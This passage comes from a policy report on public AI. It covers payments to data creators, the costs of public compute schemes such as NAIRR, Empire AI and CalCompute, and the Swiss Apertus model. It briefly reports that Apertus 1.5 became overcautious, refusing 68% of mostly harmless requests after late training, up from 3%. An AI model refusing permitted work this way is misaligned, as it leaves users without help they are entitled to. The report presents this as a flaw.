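| By length, if the average book has 80,000 words | $1,500 for a 50,000-word novel, $6,000 for a 200,000-word history |
| By share of training data, if books make up a tenth and 100 million people wrote the rest | $240 per book, $10.80 per other writer |

If an author and a publisher split the equal payment in half, each gets $1,200. Under the last rule, finding and paying each of the 100 million people might cost more than the $10.80 they would receive, so a collective body could do more good by spending the money on something they share.

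The settlement used a price per work because the claim was about copying. In June 2025 the judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, so it did not need the authors' permission. The sum therefore reflects what Anthropic risked in court. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or $75 billion for 500,000 works. In some circumstances a court can award as little as $200 per work, or $100 million in total. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) expects authors in other cases to treat $3,000 as a starting point, although the settlement does not bind other courts.

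A class action avoids the delay of signing people up, because it includes everyone affected unless they opt out. But it works only after a company has probably broken the law, and it gives authors no say over how anyone uses their books in the future.

Private licensing deals do not seem to do better for individuals. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, studied 73 public data deals. Most of the value went to companies that aggregate data, and the documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. The terms of many deals were secret, so some creators may have received more than the records show. Still, a group that wants its members to benefit needs rules for passing the money on to them.

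### A share of the profits

In 2021, years before the lawsuit, Anthropic's leaders circulated a memo about a more generous arrangement. The memo, "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", became public as evidence in the case. RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that promotes new forms of ownership and voting, describes it in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). The memo's unknown author proposed that people whose data trains a model should receive a share of its profits and equity in it, in proportion to their contribution. Companies would do this voluntarily at first, and it would eventually become a legal right. Comments in the margins show that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the idea seriously but doubted that it would come about without years of conflict.

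Suppose a developer made $10 billion a year in profit and paid 5% of it to contributors. If the money went only to the 500,000 works in the settlement, each would earn $1,000 a year and pass the one-off payment of $2,400 in the third year. If books made up a tenth of the training data and received a tenth of the money, with the rest split among 100 million other writers, each book would earn $100 a year and each of the other writers $4.50. Contributors would receive nothing in a year without profit.

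The company never adopted the plan, and no other AI company has publicly proposed one like it. RadicalxChange blames competition, since a company that pays for data is at a disadvantage against rivals that take it for free. Competition also lowers the price that sellers of data can get. Suppose two news agencies have nearly identical archives, each worth $100,000 to a developer on its own. Once the developer has bought one, the other adds almost nothing, so each agency has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to zero. If they sell together, they can ask for up to $100,000 and split the money.

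American antitrust law may treat an agreement among rights holders to negotiate together as an illegal cartel. RadicalxChange wants a narrow exemption that would let groups of rights holders negotiate with large AI developers and go to binding arbitration if talks fail. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 gave farmers a similar exemption, which allowed their cooperatives to bargain together. RadicalxChange proposed a "Data Freedom Act" in 2020, and the Trump administration has since urged Congress to let rights holders negotiate collectively. A related bill for news publishers repeatedly passed a Senate committee but never reached a full Senate vote.

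Economists could divide the money using the Shapley value, which averages what each dataset adds over every possible order of adding the datasets. It would give the two news agencies $50,000 each. Calculating it for millions of contributors takes an enormous amount of computation, which AI companies use as an argument against paying. RadicalxChange points to work by the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez, who argue that rough estimates are enough. Developers already know what proportion of each kind of data they use, and they measure how much a model improves with more data. Those two figures could set each group's share and the total payment.

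This might produce a fair division between novelists and photographers, but it would not settle who owes what to whom. Even with an antitrust exemption, developers can refuse to negotiate as long as courts regard training as fair use. Collective bargaining would also raise costs for everyone who trains models, including cooperatives and public agencies, and the largest companies could afford them most easily. Contributors with a profit share have no control over what the model does, and those in a data trust have some control over their data but often earn nothing from it.

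### Where pooling gives leverage

A group has bargaining power if its data is scarce, nobody has copied it yet and the group can refuse access. Health records often meet these conditions. Hospitals can be slow to release one patient's file, but Pentland pointed out to MIT Sloan that a cooperative asking for 10,000 records would be harder to put off. Medical studies may also need long-term access to the same patients' data, so a trust with thousands of willing patients would have something valuable to withhold. Its members should negotiate before they share anything, since researchers can later refuse to delete data that their study needs.

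A data trust that used its bargaining power to hold out for the highest price could delay a medical treatment. Nicole and colleagues note that shared health data was essential to the responses to HIV and COVID-19. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that governments might require every trust to share certain health data, which would protect the public but weaken the trusts.

Speakers of a small language have a strong bargaining position if they hold most of the recordings and texts in it. Under the same assumption about errors as before, a developer that lost 90% of its data in a language would see the reducible error rise by about 26%. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from Māori speakers, built its own speech recognition system from them and kept control of the recordings. But a company may decide that a language with few customers is not worth paying for,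 and speakers may benefit more from building their own service, as Te Hiku Media did, than from a licence fee.

Archives can bargain over documents that exist in only one place. An archive can set conditions before it scans a collection of letters, and it can pool its transcriptions, as members of READ-COOP do to train models that read handwriting. It loses most of its bargaining power as soon as it publishes the scans online without restrictions.

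## Building public compute and sharing it out

A group that pools its own recordings, as Te Hiku Media did, still needs chips to train and run a model. Russell Wald of Stanford University says in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* that even the best-resourced American universities usually have only a few hundred advanced chips, while the largest technology companies have hundreds of thousands. Several governments now provide chips, or money to rent them, to researchers and organisations that cannot afford their own.

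*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) is a study of these programmes for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. It draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts from Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the US. It defines public compute as programmes that use government money to give a particular group access to computing. This includes vouchers for commercial cloud services, even though the public doesn't own the hardware.

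### Owning chips or renting them

Some governments build general-purpose supercomputers, which mostly serve scientists. Others build clusters specifically for AI or support many small centres in different regions. Governments can also pay part of the bill when approved users rent chips from private companies.

Renting compute is quicker than building it, and the supplier bears much of the risk of buying the wrong hardware. ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer, has no GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and some experts now think leaving them out was a mistake. India dropped a plan for a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs and decided to spend about £417 million over five years on subsidies that let companies choose their chips. Some Chinese cities offer start-ups vouchers that cut the cost of compute by 40% to 50%. But the government has little control over how providers run their machines,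 and users are left with none when the subsidy ends.

California is trying both approaches. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the governor announced a half-price contract for state agencies to use Anthropic's Claude. The state's community colleges are asking for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, which they say would cost a fraction of what commercial services charge. inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum price of $10 per user per month. At that price, $21 million would buy licences for 175,000 people for a year, so the colleges' network would save money only if it served more people or lasted longer.

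### What an hour on a chip costs

A chip costs its owner almost as much when it is idle as when it is busy. Suppose a public agency pays $40,000 for each installed chip and keeps it for five years, or 43,800 hours. If users keep the chip busy 80% of the time, the purchase price comes to

$40,000 / (43,800 × 0.8) = $1.14 per hour of use

At 40% use it comes to $2.28. The table adds power and staff but leaves out interest. It assumes that each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts around the clock at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that ten people who cost $200,000 a year each can run a cluster of 1,000 chips.

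| Cost per hour of use | 80% use | 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $1.14 | $2.28 |
| Power | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Staff | $0.29 | $0.57 |
| Total | $1.58 | $3.15 |

If a cloud company charges $2.50 an hour for the same chip, owning costs the agency less than renting at 80% use and more at 40%, with the break-even point at about 50%. Small clusters cost more per chip to staff because they need almost as many specialists as large ones. A university that employed four people to run 100 chips would pay $1.14 per hour of use for staff alone, even at 80% use, so universities have good reason to share a site.

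Ageing chips weaken the case for owning rather than renting. Empire AI, New York's public research cluster, switched on its first machine in 2024 and its second in August 2026. The second has 2.8 times as many chips but 11 times the training capacity and 40 times the inference capacity, according to University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026). Each new chip can do about four times as much training work as an old one and about 14 times as much inference. Rental prices for old chips tend to fall when much better ones arrive. If the $2.50 price fell by 30% a year, it would average $1.39 over five years, and the agency would have to keep its chips busy 91% of the time to match that average.

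Rental prices could also rise. If OpenAI and Anthropic end up using most of the world's compute, as Epoch AI projects, small customers may struggle to rent chips at all. A public cluster would protect its users from that.

### NAIRR, Empire AI and CalCompute

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States mostly coordinates access to computers that other organizations own. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Its users get time on government supercomputers, and companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits and other resources. Davies and Vipra put the pilot's funding at $30 million from the government and $80 million from private partners. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) calculated that it provided about as much computing power as 5,000 H100 chips,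 too little for the country's researchers.

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but NSF is now making it permanent. In September 2026 the agency announced an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with a partner in Texas. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the centre will receive $35 million over five years. She also reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. The money pays for a national portal, training and user support, so NAIRR will still depend on its partners for chips. NSF says it has more than 25 private-sector partners.

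New York chose to own its machines through Empire AI, a $500 million consortium of the state, its universities and private donors. Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025) lists $275 million from the state, $50 million from new members and $25 million over ten years from the State University of New York. The Simons Foundation, a private charity, paid for the first machine, Alpha, which has 104 H100 chips. By December 2025 more than 500 researchers were involved, according to HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025).

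The second machine, Beta, cost $40 million and has 288 newer chips, or about $139,000 per chip. That is far above the $40,000 in the example, partly because the system also includes a lot of storage and extra servers for other scientific work. Over five years at 80% use, Beta costs $3.96 per chip-hour before power and staff.

The consortium's permanent building is late. Empire AI promised it for 2026 in *Who We Are*, and by August 2026 the date had slipped to the end of 2027. Officials broke ground in November 2026 and now expect it to open in late summer 2028, according to University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026). Researchers did not have to wait, because the consortium had put Alpha and Beta in an existing building elsewhere in Buffalo. If it had bought all its chips in 2024 and stored them until the new building was ready, they would have lost most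 of their value.

Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, called for a plan for a public computing cluster named CalCompute, which has not been built. The text on Counsel Stack requires a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, within the University of California if possible. A consortium of 14 unpaid members is supposed to design it, with eight seats for academics and technical experts, three for groups such as consumer advocates and three for labour organisations. The unions' seats give workers a say only in the design, since the consortium dissolves when it delivers its report. The consortium could recommend permanent seats for workers, but the law does not require it to.

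These provisions take effect only when the legislature funds them, and the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says nobody can appoint the official members until the money is provided. An independent group has instead formed its own consortium, a nonprofit also called CalCompute, with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency and researchers from seven California universities. On a fundraising page, the nonprofit says it is not a government agency and asks donors for about $13,700 for AI tools and computing time. It plans to deliver the report by the legal deadline of 1 January 2027.

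In November 2026 the agency recommended a publicly owned and operated CalCompute, which independent researchers could use to test advanced AI systems. It suggested funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay independent organisations to verify the safety of their systems. This income would come from outside the annual budget, but it would depend on how much developers spend on verification.

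### The British and European schemes

The UK's AI Research Resource gives researchers access to AI supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Engineers can upgrade parts of its modular data centre without rebuilding the rest, which should help as hardware quickly becomes outdated. The government paused a larger supercomputer that would have cost about £900 million over five to six years, then promised new investment after researchers and industry complained. Interviewees told Davies and Vipra that the UK has had to make the case again for each new national machine instead of following a long-term plan.

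EuroHPC spreads its machines across several countries. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €7 billion, half from the EU and half from the participating states. EuroHPC reserves half its computing time for researchers across the EU, and the member states decide who uses the rest. Access is free for research, and companies can apply if they commit to publishing their results. JUPITER, its largest machine, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

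Under a newer programme, the EU planned to open 15 "AI factories" by 2026. These are supercomputing centres that also support start-ups and industries such as health and manufacturing. The plan included nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. Nagar and Eaves doubt that this will close Europe's gap with the United States.

The European Commission also plans "gigafactories" with private partners, each with roughly 100,000 advanced chips. At $40,000 per chip, the chips for one gigafactory would cost $4 billion and lose an average of $800 million in value a year over five years, even if nobody used them. A wrong forecast of demand would cost far more there than at a university cluster.

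| Scheme | Chips | Money | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Equivalent of about 5,000 H100s in 2025 | $110 million for the pilot, $35 million for the operations centre | About 900 research teams and educators |
| Empire AI | 104 H100s and 288 newer chips | $500 million | Ten institutions |
| CalCompute | None | None from the state | None |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 at Isambard-AI | Not comparable | Mainly researchers |
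| EuroHPC | About 24,000 in its largest machine | About €7 billion for 2021–2027 | Researchers, public bodies and companies |

A single private site, serving one company, is much larger than any of these. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists at least 131,000 chips at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and Crusoe are building for OpenAI, and a target of 450,000. If each of these chips and each of Beta's counts as two H100s, and each Isambard-AI chip counts as one, then NAIRR, Empire AI and Isambard-AI together have the equivalent of about 11,000 H100s. Abilene's first 131,000 chips provide more than 23 times as much compute, and about seven times as much as all three plus JUPITER.

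### Dividing the hours

Public clusters are usually open to academics first. NAIRR also accepts educators, nonprofits and some small businesses, and CalCompute's supporters want to include community organisations. Davies and Vipra warn that schemes may keep serving a small group who already know how to apply. Their interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups need a few GPUs and help with software, rather than an enormous machine. For those users, more support staff might help more than extra chips.

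Empire AI measures computing time in service units. An hour on one of Alpha's chips uses one unit, and an hour on one of Beta's uses two. Each institution's allocation is 700,000 units a year, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*. In an example from Empire AI's *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta*, an institution divides its allocation among 35 projects. Each project gets about 20,000 units, enough to use 2.3 H100s all year or the whole of Alpha for eight days.

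Projects that run out of units can continue only in a free queue, where the system can interrupt their jobs if others need the chips. This fills idle hours and encourages researchers to use their units promptly. Arias explains in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model* that Alpha's scheduling software puts fairness between institutions ahead of first-come, first-served order.

Equal shares suit ordinary research but make large training runs nearly impossible. DeepSeek's $5.6 million run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, four times an institution's annual allocation. A university that wanted to train a model on that scale would have to persuade other institutions to give up their computing time.

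Alpha supported more than 130 projects, and over 300 were waiting for Beta when it opened. Queues are partly a result of high utilisation, because a cluster can only start every project immediately if it often has idle chips. High utilisation keeps the cost per hour low, but researchers wait longer, and that waiting time doesn't appear in any budget.

Columbia lists a price of $0.50 per service unit. If members paid that for all 6.3 million units the two machines supply each year, the consortium would collect $3.15 million. Replacing Beta after five years would cost $8 million a year, not counting power and staff, so taxpayers or donors will have to cover most of it. The new building should keep energy costs down by using outside air for cooling and sending waste heat to other campus buildings. NAIRR avoids much of the replacement problem because companies donate some of its computing time,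 but they could stop.

### A cooperative of personal computers

A small group can also share machines that its members already own. *An AI (compute) cooperative* describes co/core, whose members run AI models for each other on their own computers, so far only Macs. A member who contributes one unit of computing can use one unit in return, and a shared pot goes back to the members. Keeping machines busy matters less than in a data centre, because members bought their computers for other reasons and an idle laptop costs the group nothing.

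The cooperative uses an open standard for requesting an answer from a model and publishing a signed record of the job. Members who dislike its rules can easily leave and set up another exchange with different prices, using the same records. The new exchange would still need enough members to have a computer available whenever someone wants one. Requests may contain private information, so members need to know whether the owner of the computer handling a request can read it.

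A Mac can run models that fit in its memory. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes if each weight is compressed to half a byte, which is small enough for many Macs. The largest open-weight models are far too big for an ordinary Mac.

Training is much harder, because the machines have to combine their updates to the weights after each step. At two bytes per weight, the updates for the same model come to 60 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would need 80 minutes to send them. Harrison's *Alpha hardware* lists network cards that carry 400 gigabits per second, which could send the same data in 1.2 seconds. In a run of 100,000 steps, the home computers would need 15 years for uploads alone. Some training methods exchange updates less often and would shorten this a great deal, but the computers would still be slow and their owners could switch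 them off at any time. Co/core could therefore run a model that somebody else trained but could hardly train a large one itself.

### Does public compute subsidise the chip makers?

Critics argue that these schemes send public money to the companies that already dominate AI. Nvidia supplied Beta's chips. In the earlier example, the chip accounts for 72% of the cost of an hour at 80% use, so a public owner avoids paying the cloud company's profit but still pays the chip maker's. Interviewees told Davies and Vipra that some voucher schemes needlessly subsidise deals between large domestic companies and foreign hardware suppliers. Governments rely on suppliers to teach their staff the software, which makes it harder to switch suppliers later. A company could train a model on public machines and keep all the profit.

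NSF answers that NAIRR's partnership with companies has enabled research and teaching that might not have happened otherwise. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit EleutherAI, told Marketplace that researchers need to be able to study risks without the approval or money of powerful technology companies. EleutherAI built its own models to study how to stop a model from giving instructions for bioweapons, which outsiders cannot study in the same depth on closed commercial models. But it relies on grants and donated cloud services, so it would be a natural user of a publicly owned cluster.

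The terms of a scheme can also limit the subsidy. Davies and Vipra suggest requiring users to publish their findings and share the models they train, while still allowing them to sell products based on this work. Independent boards with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies could allocate computing time. A public cluster could also reserve some capacity for testing hardware from smaller suppliers.

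Software that works on different kinds of chip is probably the most useful protection. The US Department of Energy's portable software has helped its laboratories move smoothly between several generations of hardware. Public buyers have much less power to change the market through their orders. Oracle delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene in a single quarter of 2026, about 450 times as many as Beta contains. Davies and Vipra accept that public compute cannot break up this concentration by itself, and want competition authorities to consider requiring Nvidia to give rivals fair access to CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program its chips.

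## Training a public model and keeping it in use

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained a public language model called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They used the centre's Alps supercomputer in Lugano, which is also public. Keeping the model in use has been difficult since its first release in September 2025, because someone has to run it for people who don't own suitable chips, and companies keep releasing better models.

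### What the Swiss built

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained the first release on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in more than 1,000 languages. About 40% of the data was not in English. For version 1.5, released in July 2026, they continued training the original models, using 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion more for the large one. Version 1.5 accepts images and audio and can work through a problem step by step before answering. It can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as the first release.

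*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) extends full openness beyond weights, data and code to the training recipe and the model's values. The values are in a charter of principles that the developers train the model to follow, so anyone who disagrees with a principle can change it and retrain. The developers used only openly available data and removed personal information from the text. They also dropped pages from websites that now ask AI developers not to use them, including copies made before the request.

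The first release and related research received over 10 million chip-hours on Alps, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. CSCS and the board that oversees the federal universities funded the work, with contributions from the telecoms company Swisscom. Version 1.5 received another 9 million, of which the main training runs used only about 2 million and the rest went to work such as experiments, later training stages and testing. At $1.58 an hour, the cost of a heavily used public chip in the earlier example, 19 million chip-hours would cost about $30 million, excluding researchers' salaries.

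Critics thought even the first version was a waste of money. SwissCommunity quotes the journalist François Pilet, who put its cost at ten million Swiss francs and mocked the model for placing Chillon Castle on a rock in the middle of a lake.

### How far behind it is

The table shows the percentage of points that six open models scored in tests by Xu and colleagues, who switched off step-by-step reasoning in every model. The last row is the simple average score across the 19 tests in their main comparison of large models.

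| Test | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 3.1 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, in billions | 70 | 70 | 32 | 70 | 27 | 31 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
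| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Average of 19 tests | 51 | 65 | 69 | 74 | 79 | 80 |

Version 1.5 is a big improvement, but it still scores below Llama 3.3 on 17 of the 19 tests. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, 19 months before Apertus 1.5, so the large Apertus is more than 19 months behind the best open-weight models of its size. The small Apertus beats Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, on 14 of the 19 tests, so it is probably less than 24 months behind. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. Apertus 1.5 was therefore about two years behind the best closed models when it came out, and companies have released stronger ones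 since.

The real gap is probably larger, because Xu and colleagues compare Apertus only with models of up to 70 billion weights, and the biggest open-weight models are many times that size. Switching off reasoning also understates the difference. With reasoning on, the large Apertus solves 22% of the problems in a 2025 American school mathematics competition, while the reasoning version of OLMo 3.1 solves 79%. Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, on the project's own site, says Apertus is competitive with top open models of equal size, but that claim is hard to defend for the large model.

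These comparisons include no closed frontier models. Xu and colleagues do mention a very difficult translation test that included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The small Apertus scored 1.32%, beating both Haiku and Google Translate. That is about 12 of the 911 texts, and the large Apertus managed only about six, so the result is weak evidence that Apertus translates better.

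Apertus is strongest in languages that companies neglect. Bilingual raters scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. The small Apertus 1.5 received 77 out of 100. EuroLLM, which is almost three times its size, received 3.5, and a similarly small model from the French company Mistral received zero. The raters came from among the developers and their professional contacts, but the gap is too wide for bias to explain.

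Other weaknesses matter more to ordinary users. The large Apertus 1.5 gives false answers to 60% of short factual questions, slightly more than version 1.0. It has also become too cautious. Its refusal rate on a set of requests that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless rose from 3% to 68% during the last stages of training.

### Why it lags

The largest training runs for version 1.5 used 2,048 chips, roughly a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The developers also had to share Alps with other scientists, and for about two weeks they could train only at night and at weekends because another project needed the whole machine. They stopped the large model's run before it had gone through all its image and audio data, and on most image tests it is hardly better than the small one.

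But more chips would not have closed the whole gap. Xu and colleagues estimate that training the first Apertus took about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which implies roughly 9 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's best-known run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, on different chips, and produced a much stronger model. Openness is not the main cause either, since OLMo is also fully open and beats the large Apertus on 12 of the 19 tests with less than half the weights.

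A large part of the difference seems to come from post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. In one stage, another model judges several answers to the same question, and Apertus learns to prefer the better ones. This raised the large model's average on the developers' own tests from 55% to 61%, and the final part of the stage took less than 12 hours on 576 chips. In another stage, a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. The small model was still improving when the developers ended that stage. They also left out practice with tools, such as search engines, because their servers were too slow. Apertus is therefore poorly suited to carrying out long tasks as an agent.

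Such gains depend more on skilled people and time than on chips. The core team for version 1.5 had 23 people, with help from many contributors. They dropped one stage from the large model's training because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics, and found after the release that the cause was an inconsistent setting. A bigger team might have caught that earlier.

Companies also learn from millions of users. In September 2026 Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant Lumo and agreed to pass on feedback from users who volunteer it. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the Apertus project, said in ICTjournal's *L’IA suisse Apertus s’associe à Lumo, l’assistant IA de Proton* (2026) that open models had lacked this kind of feedback. Volunteers will probably supply much less feedback than a large company gets.

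### BLOOM and OpenEuroLLM

A public project can lose its lead quickly if nobody is responsible for the next version. BigScience, a research workshop of hundreds of volunteers, trained BLOOM on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay and released it in July 2022. At 176 billion weights, it was one of the largest open models. Later that year the collaboration published a version that could follow instructions, but it never trained a successor. In early 2023 Meta released LLaMA, whose much smaller models performed better, and most developers built on those instead.

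European countries then trained a series of models for their own languages, such as GPT-SW3 for Swedish and Poro for Finnish. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these separate projects divided public computing time so finely that none had enough to train a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM is an attempt by 20 institutions to pool their efforts. It has received more than 10 million chip-hours on four European supercomputers, about as much as Switzerland alone gave to the first Apertus and related research. So far it has released small reference models for comparison. Tan and colleagues call the quality of such European models unremarkable next to Qwen or DeepSeek.

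### Why weights alone are not a service

Anyone can download Apertus, but most people don't have a chip that can run the large version and don't want to set one up. Tan and colleagues argue that this need for computing power is the main difference between open models and earlier open-source software. A volunteer can improve a free text editor with only a laptop, and hosting a copy costs almost nothing, but a language model uses chip time for every answer. Tan and colleagues compare open models to a library so large that visitors can't find its free books without paying a private guide.

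An open model is harder to improve when many organisations each run their own copy, because each sees only its own users' questions and complaints and can't easily share them with the developers. A company that runs a closed model sees all of this feedback in one place and can use it to train the next version. Even open-source programmers supply companies with such data, because the cheapest way to use the best coding assistants is through the companies' own software, which can record how the programmers work.

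Tan and colleagues conclude that governments should pay for inference and post-training as well as the initial training, and that publicly accountable institutions should host the models. They answer the objection that commercial hosts already offer open models cheaply by arguing that a company can change its terms or stop releasing models. Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026, and Meta has reportedly planned no further open Llama models after Llama 4. The argument is stronger for future models than for existing ones, because any host can keep offering weights already published under a permissive licence.

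They also answer the objection that public bodies are slow and easily captured by private interests, pointing to GPS and the internet as publicly funded successes. Those examples show that governments can finance a technology for years before it has a market, but they are weaker evidence that a public body can keep a chatbot competitive from one month to the next.

### The Public AI Inference Utility

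Joshua Tan, the first author of that paper, is also the lead maintainer of the Public AI Inference Utility, so he is arguing for public funding for the kind of organisation he runs. The Utility is a nonprofit that offers Apertus to people outside Switzerland through a free chat website and a developer platform. In Switzerland, Swisscom offers the model to business customers, and CSCS offers it to academics.

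The Utility relies on donated computing time. For the launch month, September 2025, it set aside more than 115,000 chip-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). Amazon's cloud business led the list of donors, which also included the Swiss cloud company Exoscale and public computing centres in Switzerland and Australia.

That allocation is equivalent to about 160 chips running day and night. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, it would cost about $290,000 a month, or $3.5 million a year. If use grew tenfold, the bill would too, and free users would bring in no money to pay it. Donors could also withdraw at any time, and the most prominent one sells access to rival AI models. Unless the Utility charges heavy users or gets regular government funding, it has a financial reason not to want Apertus to become too popular.

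### Who uses it

Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had passed four million downloads by its first anniversary. Llama 3.1 8B alone had six million a month in early 2026, according to Tan and colleagues. Downloads are a poor guide to use, because one organisation may download a model many times and another may download it once to serve thousands of people. Apertus's developers told the Swiss software company ti&m that they cannot fully track who uses it.

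Some of the uses are easy to identify:

- The canton of Ticino is introducing its own translation service for civil servants, who handle confidential documents in languages such as Italian, German and Ukrainian. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that the canton wanted to keep both the documents and the technology under its own control.
- Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus on local machines to prepare political news for its daily newsletter. Its journalists can also search years of debates in the cantonal parliament for politicians who have changed their positions, according to CSCS (2026).
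- EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical models.
- Current AI, an international partnership that aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI, built a chatbot called Alpha Chat on Apertus in seven weeks. The chatbot does not present itself as a person, and users can delete all their data with one click, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

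Large companies may be harder to win over. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model focused on transparency and privacy* reports that big banks such as UBS already use products from OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Would it be cheaper to adapt someone else's model?

Ticino and Bajour needed a model they could run on their own machines, and any good open-weight model would have worked. Google's Gemma 4 has less than half as many weights as the large Apertus but scores higher on 17 of the 19 tests, including the one about Switzerland. A canton could download it, adapt it and rent a chip to run it all year for about $22,000. The Swiss spent more than a thousand times that on computing for Apertus.

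Adapting a model to public values can be cheap too. The last training stage of the small Apertus took two hours on 128 chips, which would cost about $640 to rent, and raised the model's score for following the charter from 57% to 67%. A similar stage on the large model, which the developers got working only after the release, added about two points. A public body that applied the same method to Gemma would still have to pay the staff who write the charter and check the results, but it would not need a supercomputer.

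Schlag told CSCS that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and that its purpose is to be trustworthy and transparent. Its full openness gives it advantages that Gemma lacks. A lawyer can check whether the training data included a particular source, and a medical researcher can check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. Scientists can study copies saved during training to find out when an unwanted behavior first appeared. Current AI chose Apertus partly because it could trace where the data came from. For a civil servant who wants a letter translated, though, a more accurate model is probably more useful than these advantages.

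Openness doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. Outsiders can look for the cause in the training data, which they can't do with a closed model, but someone still has to fix the problem.

Apertus also depends partly on companies' models. Its developers used answers from Qwen, Kimi and other open-weight models to teach it to follow instructions, and used a Qwen model to judge its answers in later stages. Apertus's answers sometimes name another provider as its creator, especially in less common languages. Xu and colleagues found no such claims in the post-training data and suspect that they come from training on text written by other models. If companies stopped publishing strong models, the Swiss developers would have to replace part of their training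 method.

The best argument for training a public model is still that the supply of other people's models could stop. A country that only adapts those models may then have nobody who can train one. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), notes that students at ETH Zurich and EPFL can work on a modern AI model during their studies, which few students elsewhere can do. The $30 million for computing, about $3 per Swiss resident, is a modest price for keeping that skill in the country.

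Much of that skill could come from smaller models. Continuing to train the 8-billion-weight Apertus took about 225,000 chip-hours, compared with 1.5 million for the large one. The small model is the best fully open model of its size at following instructions and on tests of general and cultural knowledge. A public team could concentrate on models like this, where it comes closest to matching the companies, and adapt the best open-weight model when a public service needs something stronger.

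## Pooling several countries' money for a frontier model

Computing for Apertus cost Switzerland about $30 million, less than 3% of the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading training run of 2026. Their blueprint for mid-sized countries to close that gap together was published through the University of Oxford in November 2025. Its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

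### What the blueprint proposes

The partners would be "bridge powers". Abecassis and colleagues define these as countries with strong AI researchers, data and computers but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone, and do not name the members. In their chart of known AI clusters, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 231,000 for China and about 1.08 million for the United States.

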